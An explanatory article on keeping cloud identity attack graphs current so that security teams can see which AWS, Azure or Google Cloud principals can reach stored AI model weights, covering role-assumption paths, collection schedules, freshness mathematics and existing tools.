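# Keeping identity attack graphs current as cloud infrastructure changes

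## What an identity attack graph shows and why it goes out of date

An identity attack graph maps who can gain access to what in a cloud, and by which route. Its nodes are principals, which are identities that can make requests to the cloud (users, roles and service accounts), and resources, such as storage buckets and encryption keys. Each edge represents one way to gain control of, or access to, the node it points to. A security team uses the graph to work out what an attacker could reach after taking over one identity, including through any other identities the attacker could then take on.

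Researchers introduced attack graphs in the 1990s, and *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) sorts 70 named kinds of them. Many show flaws in software on networked machines. An identity attack graph doesn't depend on such flaws, because its arrows are permissions that somebody granted, usually for a good reason. The danger comes from how those permissions combine.

The asset to protect here is an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Someone who has the weights needs only suitable hardware and some software to run the model. The graph therefore only has to show which principals can get read access to the weights today.

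### Principals, policies, roles and keys

A cloud provider rents out computers and storage, which customers control by sending requests, such as to read a file or start a machine. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the provider in the example below, every customer has one or more accounts, which contain resources and principals. A large company may group hundreds of accounts into one organisation.

A user is a lasting identity, typically for a person. A role has no password of its own; a person or program takes it on temporarily and acts with its permissions. Other clouds give programs a similar identity called a service account.

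Policies determine which requests succeed. A policy is a document that allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, and several usually apply at once. Some are attached to the principal, some to the resource, and some set limits for a whole organisation. *AWSHound* (2026), the security company SpecterOps' account of its free graph-building tool for AWS, points out that a request's success depends not only on the principal making it but also on the action, the resource, and the circumstances of the request, such as where it comes from. A change to any of the four can change the outcome, and policies combine differently from one AWS service to the next.

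Taking on a role is called assuming it. The caller must have permission to assume the role, and the role's trust policy must allow the caller. The caller can then use the role's permissions, which may include permission to assume another role. A principal with no direct access to a file may therefore be able to read it through a chain of roles.

A bucket can store encrypted files while a separate service holds the key, which has its own access policy. A principal that can read the bucket but can't use the key gets an error when it requests a file. SpecterOps stresses that different rules govern reading a bucket and decrypting with a key, and that a tool can't reliably infer one permission from the other.

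### A small graph, edge by edge

This example uses an invented AWS organisation with 200 accounts, 12,000 users and roles, and 40 buckets of weights. Each day, 10 changes affect access to those buckets.

One account has a bucket, weights-prod, whose files are encrypted with a key, weights-key. The role train-job, which runs training, can read the bucket and decrypt with the key, which gives the graph its first two edges. The role backup can read the bucket, which gives a third edge, but has no permission on the key. The role ci-deploy, which the company's automated build system uses, has no edges to the bucket, the key or the other two roles.

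Then the permissions change twice. Change 1 lets ci-deploy assume backup, perhaps so that the build system can start a backup before each release. Change 2 lets backup decrypt with weights-key, the sort of fix an engineer makes when backups keep failing with an access error.

| | Can read the bucket | Can decrypt | Role assumption | Can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | train-job, backup | train-job | none | train-job |
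| After Change 1 | train-job, backup | train-job | ci-deploy → backup | train-job |
| After Change 2 | train-job, backup | train-job, backup | ci-deploy → backup | train-job, backup, ci-deploy |

A search that only follows chains of arrows is wrong after both changes. After Change 1, an unbroken chain runs from ci-deploy through backup to weights-prod, so the search reports that ci-deploy can read the weights. It can't, because backup can't decrypt them. Someone investigates the alert, finds it false, and perhaps mutes it. Change 2 then gives ci-deploy access to the weights, but the search reports nothing new because the chain to the bucket already existed. Change 2 doesn't mention ci-deploy, so an engineer who reviewed it alone would see only one role gaining one permission.

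The fix is to make the last step depend on both permissions together. Let *R* be the set of principals that can read the bucket and *D* the set that can decrypt with the key. A principal *p* can read the weights if some chain of role assumptions, possibly of length zero, leads from *p* to a member of *R* ∩ *D*. At the start, *R* = {train-job, backup} and *D* = {train-job}, so only train-job is in both. Change 2 adds backup to *D*, so backup can now read the weights, and so can ci-deploy, which can reach backup through role assumption.

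In this example, the storage service decrypts the files and checks both permissions against the principal that made the request, so *p* cannot combine one role's right to read with another role's right to decrypt. If the team had encrypted the files itself before uploading them, *p* could combine the two, and it would be enough to check that *p* can reach some member of *R* and some member of *D*. Whoever builds the graph therefore has to know whether each bucket's files are decrypted by the storage service or were encrypted by the team before upload.

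Older attack graphs can already represent a step that requires more than one condition. Wachter describes a family of graphs in which each node is a condition and the arrows show which conditions a step requires and which it brings about. In such a graph, reading the weights would require two conditions, "can read the bucket" and "can decrypt".

### Existing graphs of this kind

BloodHound, a graph tool from SpecterOps, is a current example. The company had used it to map identity systems such as Microsoft's Active Directory, and in July 2026 it added AWS to the commercial edition. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) lists ten areas of AWS, more than 20 types of resource and over 150 kinds of relationship. The graph is meant to show, among other things, who can decrypt with a key or give themselves that ability, and who can read or overwrite a bucket. AWSHound, a free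 collector, followed in August. It reads permission state so that BloodHound can search it.

AWSHound merges some combinations of permissions into a single edge. For example, creating a role, attaching a policy to it and assuming it are three separate permissions, each of limited use without the others, but a principal that holds all three can make itself an administrator. The tool therefore draws one edge from that principal to the whole account and lists the three permissions on the edge. It draws separate edges for reading a bucket and for decrypting with a key, so a query about encrypted weights has to check for both edges. The bucket collector is the only one that is off by default, so anyone adapting the tool to weights also has to turn it on.

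The graphs get large. In one run over more than 500 accounts, SpecterOps produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. AWS provides a simulator for testing permissions, but it evaluates one principal at a time and does not follow chains.

No AI developer seems to have published an identity attack graph of its own weight storage, which is unsurprising because an accurate one would show thieves how to reach the weights. Even the example attack paths in SpecterOps' account of AWSHound come from a demonstration organisation that its staff built.

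### What counts as weight storage

Weight storage means the buckets, disks, disk snapshots and registries that hold model weights, together with the keys that decrypt them. A disk snapshot is a copy of a disk at one moment. A registry is a store of packaged software or models that other machines can download. The keys are included because a principal that can rewrite a key's policy can give itself permission to decrypt the weights.

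Copies of the weights are also targets, because a copy works as well as the original and has its own permissions. If the team removes train-job's access to weights-prod, any copy that train-job made last month in another bucket stays as open as it was. Disk snapshots are easy to overlook for the same reason, since an engineer can lock down a disk and leave its snapshot readable from another account. The set of things to protect grows whenever a training run saves its progress or a backup job finishes, so a graph with a fixed list of 40 buckets will eventually leave some weights out.

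### Why developers guard weights, and what they have promised

A 2024 report by RAND, a US research institute, made the standard case for protecting AI model weights. Weights hold the results of a developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing in one set of files, and a thief who takes them gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, describes the report's main products as a list of 38 distinct ways to attack and a scale of five security levels. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report.

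In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that each developer policy it studied included a commitment to protect the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that keep the risk acceptable.

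In February, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0, which is looser in form and which it calls a voluntary framework. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the security measures each would require, and they call the revision the most significant so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, devotes much of its space to published risk reports and outside review of them.

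Governments have started to ask about access more directly. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) described an unpublished US framework, also voluntary, under which developers submit models for a 30-day review. During that time the models would reportedly be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees, apparently including the developer's own, would face limits on using them. Limiting staff access effectively requires a complete list of who has it, which in the example above would have to include everyone who can run ci-deploy.

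*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a December Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's scale. Level 3 is adequate against criminals but not against skilled state hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, named tighter limits on employees' access among the remedies. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). In its August risk report, Anthropic nonetheless put sophisticated insiders and state attackers using novel exploits outside the scope of its current safeguards.

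An identity attack graph helps with only part of this, because it covers insiders and stolen identities but not someone who walks out with a disk. Borrowed access is still a real risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but the graph is meant to find this kind of route, where someone gets in through access intended for somebody else.

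### How permissions change under the graph

Engineers in most large organisations describe their cloud in files, a practice known as infrastructure as code. For example, a file might declare the role backup and its policies. To change the role, an engineer edits the file and a colleague reviews the edit. A tool then compares the files with the cloud and prints a plan, which lists the changes it will make so that the cloud matches the files. When the team approves the plan, the tool applies it in a step called a deployment.

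The other way is a direct edit, in which someone changes the policy through the provider's website or by running a command. The files stay the same, so the declared permissions no longer match the actual ones. This mismatch is called drift. Direct edits are normal in an emergency, and some programs make them all day as part of their normal operation.

Either change in the example could be made through a deployment or by a direct edit. The team can test a planned deployment before applying it to see whether it opens a new path to the weights. A direct edit takes effect immediately, so the team can only catch it afterward. If Change 2 were a direct edit, a reviewer reading the deployment files would still see a backup role that cannot decrypt.

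New paths can also open without any edit to the policies that protect the weights. A trust policy may admit a whole account, and SpecterOps points out that this can in practice mean every principal in the account, "including ones that did not exist when the policy was written". If backup had such a trust policy, a role added later with a broad permission to assume roles would have a path to weights-prod as soon as it was created.

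SpecterOps, a vendor, says a mature organisation makes thousands of changes a day. That is a round number, its announcement gives no data to support it, and most such changes have nothing to do with weights. Even at the example's rate of 10 relevant changes a day, a graph rebuilt every midnight would be about ten changes behind by the following evening. Some of its arrows would show access that no longer exists, which wastes an investigator's time. Some real paths would also be missing, which is worse because the team would think it was safe.

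Even a graph that updates continuously lags slightly behind the cloud. According to *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (Pathak, 2026), a change typically takes seconds to appear in the graph when the provider's event stream drives updates, and longer when the system polls for them. In Pathak's design, every node and edge has two kinds of timestamp, for when it existed in the cloud and when the system observed it, so users can see how old each part of the graph is.

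Keeping the graph current is therefore a pipeline that never finishes, with six steps:

1. Set a freshness target: how long a new path to the weights may exist before the graph shows it.
2. Collect the permission state, by full scans, by listening for changes, or both.
3. Recompute the edges and paths that the new data affects.
4. Compare the result with the declared infrastructure and with the access paths that the organisation has already accepted.
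5. Gate deployments, so that a plan which opens an unapproved path stops before anyone applies it.
6. Test the pipeline itself, by making harmless changes with known effects and timing how long each takes to show up.

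## How fresh the graph must be

To set a freshness target, a team needs to know how often the relevant permissions change, how long a dangerous grant lasts, and how fast an intruder acts. Simple formulas cover the first two, but an intruder's speed has to come from reports of real intrusions. In one of those, the intruder needed only eight minutes.

### How often a periodic copy is correct

The simplest pipeline copies the permission state at regular intervals and rebuilds the graph from each copy. A copy can go out of date before the next one is made, just as a search engine's copies of web pages do when the pages change without notice. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina measure a copied item's freshness as the fraction of time it matches the original.

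For the graph, treat all the permissions that affect the weights as one item, so that the graph is fresh if it includes every relevant change so far. Suppose that changes follow a Poisson process, meaning that they happen at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate λ. A collection run at time 0 makes the graph correct. At a later time *t* it is still correct only if nothing has changed since, which has probability e^(−λ*t*). If the next run comes at time *T*, the average over the interval is

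(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λ*t*) d*t* = (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

The product λ*T* is the expected number of changes between runs. For 10 changes a day, average freshness is about 0.10 with daily collection, 0.37 with six-hourly collection and 0.98 with collection every five minutes. With daily collection, an investigator who opens the graph at a random moment therefore has about a 90% chance of finding at least one relevant change missing. Ten evenly spaced runs a day match the average rate at which permissions change but give a freshness of only 0.63, because some intervals contain several changes and every change has to wait for the next run. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculate that λ*T* must be below 0.46 for freshness to reach 0.8, which here means a run about every 66 minutes.

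The result depends on what counts as one item. If the 10 daily changes are spread evenly over the 40 buckets, each bucket's permissions change once every four days, and daily collection keeps the average bucket 88% fresh. The same pipeline scores only 10% if all 40 buckets count as one item. A vendor could quote the higher figure, but the lower one is more useful for protecting weights, since a single missing change may open an attack path.

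Optimising average freshness is also risky. Cho and Garcia-Molina divided five refreshes a day among five items that change one, two, three, four and five times a day. The best average came from never refreshing the fastest-changing item, because it goes stale again so quickly. That may be sensible for a search engine, but when protecting weights it could mean never refreshing the busiest account, quite possibly the one where training happens.

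Minimising age gave a safer answer. Age measures how long a copy has been out of date, and is zero while the copy is correct. The best schedule then refreshed all five items at nearly the same rate, with the fastest-changing one refreshed slightly more often. In the example, average age is 9.8 hours with daily collection and 1.5 hours with six-hourly collection. The team cares about delay, which age reflects much more closely than average freshness does.

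### Grants that come and go between runs

Suppose Change 2 is a temporary fix. An engineer lets backup decrypt with weights-key at 14:00, repairs the backup, and removes the permission at 15:00. For that hour, ci-deploy can read the weights. If the collector runs every midnight, no copy will contain the grant, and the graph will look the same the next morning as it did the day before.

Suppose the grant lasts for a time *d* and is equally likely to start at any point in the time *T* between two runs. The next run records the grant only if the grant starts within the last *d* before that run. The probability that every run misses it is therefore 1 − *d*/*T* when *d* is below *T*, and zero otherwise.

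| Collection interval | Misses a 10-minute grant | Misses a one-hour grant | Misses an eight-hour grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 99% | 96% | 67% |
| Six hours | 97% | 83% | 0% |
| One hour | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Five minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Going from daily to six-hourly collection takes four times as many runs and still misses five out of six one-hour grants. The improvement is large only when the interval is close to the length of the grant, so the team should first decide the shortest grant it needs to see, then set the interval to match.

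The formula fails if grants and runs both happen at fixed times. If a job gets an extra permission from 02:00 to 03:00 every night, no midnight copy will show it, however many months the team collects them. Varying the time of the runs solves this but lowers average freshness. Under a purely random schedule, Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for average freshness becomes 1/(1 + λ*T*), and the six-hourly figure drops from 0.37 to 0.29. A reasonable compromise is to keep the regular runs and add a few at random times. The provider's change log can also help because it still contains the grant after the permission is removed, although change events take some time to arrive.

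### When changes come in bursts

The Poisson assumption has decent support for web pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina crawled about 720,000 pages from 270 sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the distribution a Poisson process predicts. Daily crawls couldn't measure gaps shorter than a day, and they acknowledged that pages updated on a regular schedule might not fit.

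Permissions are a harder case because one deployment can change many of them at once. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) offers some evidence from a large organisation's tenant, or separate environment, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Over roughly 100 snapshots, groups of identities with different permissions ended up with identical ones about 90 times. Fifteen of these mergers appeared in a single snapshot and 10 in another. If mergers followed a Poisson process averaging one per snapshot, the chance of 15 or more at once would be about one in ten trillion. Parisel attributes the bursts to administrators standardising permissions. Mergers differ from changes in access to weights, but it would be surprising if those changes arrived much more smoothly.

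The freshness formula underestimates freshness when changes arrive in bursts. If the 10 daily changes arrive in two deployments of five, at random times, the graph goes out of date only twice a day. Average freshness then rises from 0.10 to 0.43 with daily collection and from 0.37 to 0.79 with six-hourly collection. However, a stale graph now lacks at least five changes, and changes from the same release are fairly likely to combine as Changes 1 and 2 do.

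If deployments happen at known times, the team can do much better than either figure. Suppose all 10 changes go out at 10:00 each day. If the collector runs at midnight, the graph is wrong for the 14 hours from 10:00 until midnight, for a freshness of 0.42. Moving the daily run to 10:30 raises freshness to 0.98, as good as collecting every five minutes when changes are random. So a collection run should follow every deployment, and the regular interval then only has to cover unscheduled direct edits. To estimate λ for direct edits, the team should count them in the provider's change log. Comparing successive copies of the graph undercounts them, because three changes to one role between runs look like one.

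None of this affects the maximum delay. A path that stays open will appear in the graph within *T* plus the time a run takes, whether changes are random, bunched or regular. This is another reason to state the target as a delay.

### Permissions that keep returning

A graph can be up to date and still mislead readers about what an identity will be able to do next week. Parisel's study, which is mainly about this problem, covers non-human identities (those that programs use). Its roughly 100 snapshots span about a year, or one every three to four days. About 11,000 of these identities had at least one permission at the start. Another 20,000 appeared later, some new and some reactivated, or around 55 a day. A graph limited to the original list would have left out nearly two-thirds of the identities Parisel observed over the year.

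Parisel grouped identities with matching roles at each snapshot. An arrow from one set of permissions to another means at least one identity moved from the first to the second between consecutive snapshots. Where the arrows form a loop, lost permissions can return. Parisel calls a loop a ratchet if at least one of its steps has no direct reverse. Undoing that step means going through other sets of permissions, which may be more powerful. For example, an identity might go directly from Reader to Owner but return to Reader only through Contributor.

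In one part of the tenant, 132 of about 1,200 identities had ratchets that kept recurring as Parisel varied the length of the observation window. The most persistent appeared at 18 of the 21 lengths. An audit on a quiet day would rate these identities as low-risk, so Parisel proposes scoring each one by the most powerful permissions in its loop.

In the example, if an engineer lets `backup` decrypt the weights for a restore test every month, `ci-deploy` has a path to the weights every month, even though most snapshots show none. The team should keep its old snapshots and treat a path that keeps returning as permanent until somebody removes the cause.

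Parisel also tested whether a short history is enough to identify the persistent ratchets. In the same part of the tenant, predictions from 18 or 21 snapshots raised no false alarms, while predictions from 15 raised six. Depending on the number of snapshots, the predictions missed 19% to 29% of the ratchets that persisted. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the predictions and the correct answers came from the same year of data, as Parisel acknowledges. They also come from a single tenant, and nobody has shown that the ratchets led to any security incident.

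Parisel's method also can't show whether an identity gained access to the weights or to something harmless, because it compares roles and the level at which they apply, such as a whole subscription, without distinguishing one subscription from another. Nor does it model just-in-time elevation, in which somebody gets extra permissions on request for a short period. Even if it did, snapshots three or four days apart would miss about 99% of one-hour grants, so far more permissions may come and go in that tenant than the study suggests.

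### How fast intruders move

The most useful timing comes from *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026), by Brucato and Clark of the security company Sysdig. On 28 November 2025, an intruder found a working AWS credential in a public bucket. The credential belonged to a user who could edit an existing program that ran with an administrator's permissions. The intruder rewrote the program to create new keys for an administrator. Getting from the stolen credential to those keys took eight minutes, including the time spent looking around.

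The intruder then took over more users, created a new administrator and used it to collect data, some of it from storage buckets. Brucato and Clark do not time that last stage, so the eight minutes cover only the time to gain control of the account. Weights are large files and also take time to copy, about 13 minutes for a terabyte at 10 gigabits a second. A defender might get 20 minutes in total, but it would be unwise to count on that.

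Other figures range from minutes to weeks, partly because they measure different things. Microsoft has warned that AI has cut the time attackers need after the initial compromise to minutes, according to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026). *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports eight minutes, but for logging in with stolen credentials, which is only the start of an intrusion. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a lone attacker who used AI to finish in 72 hours what would normally take weeks. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists a breach of NVIDIA's Brev service that lasted from 4 to 20 October.

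Several of these figures come from security companies, and fast intrusions make better stories than slow ones, so eight minutes is probably not typical. But weights are valuable enough to attract capable attackers, and the tools are spreading quickly. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, count 20 more related incidents in roughly the three weeks after the October list. In one intrusion they describe, the attacker started with stolen access to private code and entered the cloud through the company's build system, which the cloud was configured to trust. In the example, that attacker would start from ci-deploy.

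Frequent updates matter less when the attack path is old. In October 2026 an intruder used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, a data-processing service, to enter its customers' accounts. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) found in *Trusted by Default* that most of the roles involved were otherwise unused. The customers had created them so that Qubole could work in their accounts, and the trust policies were still in place. Every attributed request to assume a role succeeded, and in some cases the intruder downloaded entire buckets in a single session. Even a graph updated monthly would have shown these paths if it included outside accounts. Those customers needed someone to review and remove the paths, which a faster collector wouldn't have done.

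The Sysdig case involved both old and new paths. The user could edit a program that ran as an administrator before the intruder arrived, so a daily graph with the right kind of edge could have given plenty of warning. The new keys and the new administrator appeared during the intrusion, so only a graph with a delay of minutes would have helped.

### Setting the target

For paths that open while an intruder is already inside, the team can write the requirement as an inequality. Let *c* be the time it takes to collect the data and rebuild the graph, *h* the time it takes to close a path once the graph shows it, and *a* the time the intruder needs. In the worst case the path opens just after a run has started, so the team is sure of closing it in time only if

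*T* + *c* + *h* ≤ *a*

If *a* is eight minutes, collecting and rebuilding take one minute, and a program removes the new permission within two, the interval *T* can be at most five minutes. The chance that a run even starts within eight minutes of the path opening is 0.6% with daily collection and 2% with collection every six hours.

The response time often matters more than the collection interval. If an engineer has to read an alert, decide whether the path is legitimate and remove it, *h* alone will usually exceed eight minutes, and no collection interval is short enough. In that case the team has to prevent the path from opening or let a program undo certain changes automatically. Automatic removal will sometimes break a legitimate job, so it is easier to justify for the 40 buckets of weights than for everything in 200 accounts.

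A sensible target for the example is therefore that the graph should show any change affecting the 40 buckets, their keys or the roles that lead to them within five minutes. This would keep the graph about 98% fresh and reveal any grant that lasts longer than five minutes. A day is probably enough for the rest of the organisation, as long as somebody acts on what the graph shows. The team can meet the shorter target by updating the graph from change events and using slower scans to correct it, without a full scan of 200 accounts every five minutes.

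## Collecting the whole permission state on a schedule

A full collection run reads every permission that could lead to the weights and rebuilds the graph from the result. In the example organisation, a run that makes one request at a time takes about 19 minutes, which is too slow for a five-minute target but fast enough to repeat several times a day. A team that updates its graph from change events still needs full runs, because a single lost event would otherwise leave an error in the graph indefinitely.

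### One run through AWS

The collector starts in one central account, assumes a read-only role in each of the others, and works through seven steps:

1. List the organisation's accounts.
2. Read the organisation-wide policies. Service control policies limit what an account's principals can do, and resource control policies limit who can use its resources. Either kind can apply to a whole group of accounts, so the collector also records which group each account belongs to.
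3. Read the staff groups. In many companies people sign in through IAM Identity Center, an AWS service that gives groups of staff access to accounts.
4. Read each account's users, roles and groups, with their policies.
5. Read the resource policies, such as the one on weights-prod.
6. Read the keys, with their policies and any grants, which are permissions that AWS stores separately.
7. Convert everything to one format and load it into the graph.

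One type of request covers most of step 4. According to AWS's *GetAccountAuthorizationDetails*, it returns an account's users, groups, roles and policies and how they relate, including each role's trust policy. That is enough to detect Change 1, which let ci-deploy assume the backup role. Change 2, which let backup decrypt, could have been made in backup's own policy, the key's policy or a grant, so the collector has to read all three.

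AWS also writes ready-made policies that are identical in every account. The first part of AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* recommends reading these once per run, since fetching them for every account can add thousands of unnecessary requests. It also suggests AWS Config, which keeps a searchable inventory of settings across accounts, as an alternative to querying each service directly, though the team must first turn it on in every account.

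### Pages and request limits

AWS returns long lists in pages. For the request in step 4, a page holds 100 items by default and at most 1,000. AWS sometimes returns a short page when more items remain, so the collector has to check a flag in each response and keep requesting pages until the flag is false. In May, AWS (2026) doubled the maximum number of roles per account to 10,000. In an account with that many roles, a collector that stopped after one default page would miss 99% of them without any sign of an error.

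AWS also limits how fast a customer can send requests. Each request uses a token, and AWS adds new tokens at a fixed rate. For example, a customer can send a steady eight requests a second to list accounts, with short bursts of up to 12. AWS rejects, or "throttles", requests over the limit.

The limits for reading users and roles are harder to plan for. The second part of AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* explains how they work but gives no figures. One request can count against several limits, including one for the account the collector started from. In AWS's fictional example, a security team reads 1,000 accounts in parallel every hour, and many of its requests fail, as do those of other security teams. AWS advises reading the accounts one by one, spread over the day at about 41 an hour.

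The table estimates how long a run takes in the example organisation. The limits come from AWS's documentation on organisations and on assuming roles, its *Request quotas* for keys, and its *Quotas and limits in IAM Identity Center*. The estimate assumes 50 organisation-wide policies, 300 staff groups, five sets of staff permissions per account, and 20 keys per account, all in one Region (a geographic area with its own data centres). It also assumes that each request takes a tenth of a second and that the collector waits for each one to finish before sending the next.

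| What the collector reads | Requests | Limit per second | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of accounts | up to 200 | 8 | 25 s |
| Where organisation-wide policies apply | 50 | 5 | 10 s |
| Text of those policies | 50 | 2 | 25 s |
| Staff groups and their access to accounts | 1,500 | 20 | 150 s |
| Assuming a role in each account | 200 | 600 | 20 s |
| Users, roles, groups and policies | 400 | no figure given | 40 s |
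| Bucket lists, and settings of the 40 weight buckets | 400 | not a constraint here | 40 s |
| Keys, their policies and grants | 8,200 | 100 to 1,000 | 820 s |
| Total | 11,000 | | about 19 minutes |

Reading the keys takes nearly three-quarters of the time because each one needs its own requests. *Downloading Account IAM Details*, a guide to the policy-checking tool Cloudsplaining, puts the step 4 data at around 100 KB per account, which is only 20 MB for all 200. Reading only the 40 keys that protect the weight buckets would cut the run to under six minutes, but the graph could then be wrong about a copy of the weights encrypted with another key. A reasonable compromise is a short run over the known weight storage every hour or so and a full run every night.

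Reading ten accounts at once would cut the full run to about five minutes if AWS didn't throttle it. AWS's *Quotas* for its organisation-wide access scanner describes up to 100 functions running in parallel, which doesn't entirely follow AWS's own advice. The team can raise the number of parallel readers gradually and back off when requests start to fail. It should also watch for failures in other programs, because AWS's *How do I resolve API throttling or "Rate exceeded" errors* explains that everything in an account, including the website and the company's own applications, shares the same allowance. Reading key policies is safer because AWS counts those reads separately from decryption, so the collector can't slow down a training job that is decrypting files.

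### What differs in Azure and Google Cloud

Azure keeps identities in one system and permissions on resources in another. The Microsoft Entra ID directory holds the users, groups and program identities for a whole tenant, while Azure organises permissions on storage mainly by subscription, which is roughly equivalent to an AWS account. The collector has to read both and match them up.

Matching depends on writing every identifier the same way. SpecterOps' *Release Summary* warns that BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial edition, will soon stop standardising identifiers as they arrive, and that older versions of its Azure collector can then create duplicate nodes. Duplicates can hide paths. If one copy of the backup node has the arrow from ci-deploy and another has the arrow to the weights, the graph shows no path from ci-deploy to the weights through backup.

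Google Cloud groups resources into projects, and projects into folders. A permission granted on a folder applies to everything inside it, so the collector must also read the levels above each bucket. Google makes full collection much easier by providing a database that can export the metadata of all assets as of a chosen past time, as described in Google Cloud's *Cloud Asset Inventory documentation*. Google Cloud's *Exporting to Cloud Storage* gives the limit as 35 days ago. A team could therefore examine an hour when somebody had temporary access, even if no scheduled run took place during it.

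### When a snapshot mixes two moments

An AWS collector can't freeze the organisation while it reads, so its snapshot combines readings from different moments and may show a state that never existed. Suppose the collector works through one service at a time, reading the roles at 10:00 and weights-key at 10:15. The permission to decrypt is in the key's policy. The table shows two ways that changes between those readings can make the snapshot misleading.

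| | Invented path | Hidden path |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00, collector reads the roles | ci-deploy can assume backup | ci-deploy can assume backup, which can decrypt |
| 10:05 | An engineer stops ci-deploy from assuming backup | An engineer lets ci-deploy assume train-job too |
| 10:10 | An engineer lets backup decrypt | An engineer stops backup from decrypting |
| 10:15, collector reads the key | train-job and backup can decrypt | Only train-job can decrypt |
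| Could ci-deploy read the weights? | Never | The whole time |
| What the graph shows | It can | It can't |

In the hidden case, ci-deploy switches from one route to another during the run. The collector reads the roles before the new route exists and reads the key after the old route is gone, so it records neither route.

Errors of this kind need at least two changes during a run, because a snapshot taken during a single change matches the state either before or after it. With 10 random changes a day, about 0.8% of 19-minute runs contain two or more. If the changes come in two deployments of five, about 2.6% of runs overlap with a deployment, though most of those overlaps will do no harm. If the team follows AWS's advice and spreads each run over 24 hours, it avoids throttling, but practically every snapshot will contain several changes, which makes the graph less coherent.

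The simplest improvement is to finish one account before starting the next. In the example, that cuts the gap between reading a role and reading a key in the same account to under five seconds. For chains that cross accounts, the reads can still be many minutes apart. The collector can also reread every permission on a suspected path before it raises an alert, which takes a few requests and removes most invented paths. To find hidden paths, which this check misses, the team has to look in the provider's change log for changes made during the run and reread everything those changes affected.

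Also, a collector sees a changed role or policy immediately, but AWS can take several seconds or longer to enforce the change. Before it does, the graph may show a path as closed while requests along it still succeed.

### Removing what no longer exists

Loading a new snapshot adds and updates nodes and edges, but it doesn't remove those that no longer exist. Cartography, an open-source tool that builds graphs of cloud resources, removes them through a process described in its *How to write a new intel module*. Each run has an update tag, normally its start time, which the tool writes on every node and edge it finds. After loading, it deletes those that still have an older tag. If an engineer reverses Change 1, the next run writes the new tag on both roles but not on the edge from ci-deploy to backup, so the tool deletes only the edge.

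For AWS, the tool limits each deletion to the account it has just read. Without that limit, the cleanup after reading one account would delete the nodes of the other 199. The limit also means that this cleanup alone won't remove the nodes of an account that leaves the organisation, because the tool never reads that account again.

The main danger is an incomplete read. If the connection drops after three of ten pages and the cleanup runs anyway, it deletes 70% of that account's roles from the graph, including any on a path to the weights. According to Cartography's guidance for developers, the reading step should fail with an error if it can't finish, because a failed run is better than bad data. Two jobs reading the same type of resource at once may also delete each other's results, according to Cartography's advice on production use.

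BloodHound Enterprise is slower to delete objects. SpecterOps' *Data Reconciliation and Retention* explains that BloodHound updates the graph when a later collection shows that someone has removed a role assignment or group membership. But if an object is missing from a collection, BloodHound keeps it for seven days by default, in case the collector missed it. A deleted object can stay longer if another object's permissions still refer to it, because BloodHound counts each reference as a sighting.

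Since a hidden path is worse than a false alarm, a sensible rule is to delete an edge only after the collector has completely read the place where its permission would be. Otherwise, the graph should keep the edge and show when the collector last found it. Comparing counts before deleting anything also helps, and SpecterOps suggests comparing them after each load. If an account had 60 roles yesterday and has 12 today, someone should find out why before anything is deleted. JupiterOne, another graph product, hides deleted items from normal searches but keeps them for seven days so an investigator can still look them up.

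### How often existing products run

Cloud providers sell such analyses, and a team could use one instead of building a collector. Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths* describes simulations in which a virtual attacker tries to reach an organisation's most valuable resources. They run about every six hours, and at least once a day in large organisations. Creating, changing or deleting a resource doesn't trigger a new run. The simulations can represent a step that requires access to two things at once, such as reading encrypted weights. However, every simulated attack starts from the public internet, so the simulations don't cover an employee who misuses ci-deploy. They include at most 1,000 high-value resources per cloud provider, which is enough for 40 buckets.

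AWS's IAM Access Analyzer has a separate analysis for access from inside the organisation. It combines identity, resource and organisation-wide policies to work out who can use the chosen resources, and AWS says it runs daily. It produces no internal findings for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. The example organisation has 12,000, but a large company could exceed the limit. Each finding links one principal to one resource, so the team would still have to work out from a finding about backup that ci-deploy can assume that role. The team also has to set up the analysis in every Region it wants to monitor, according to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer internal access analyzer*.

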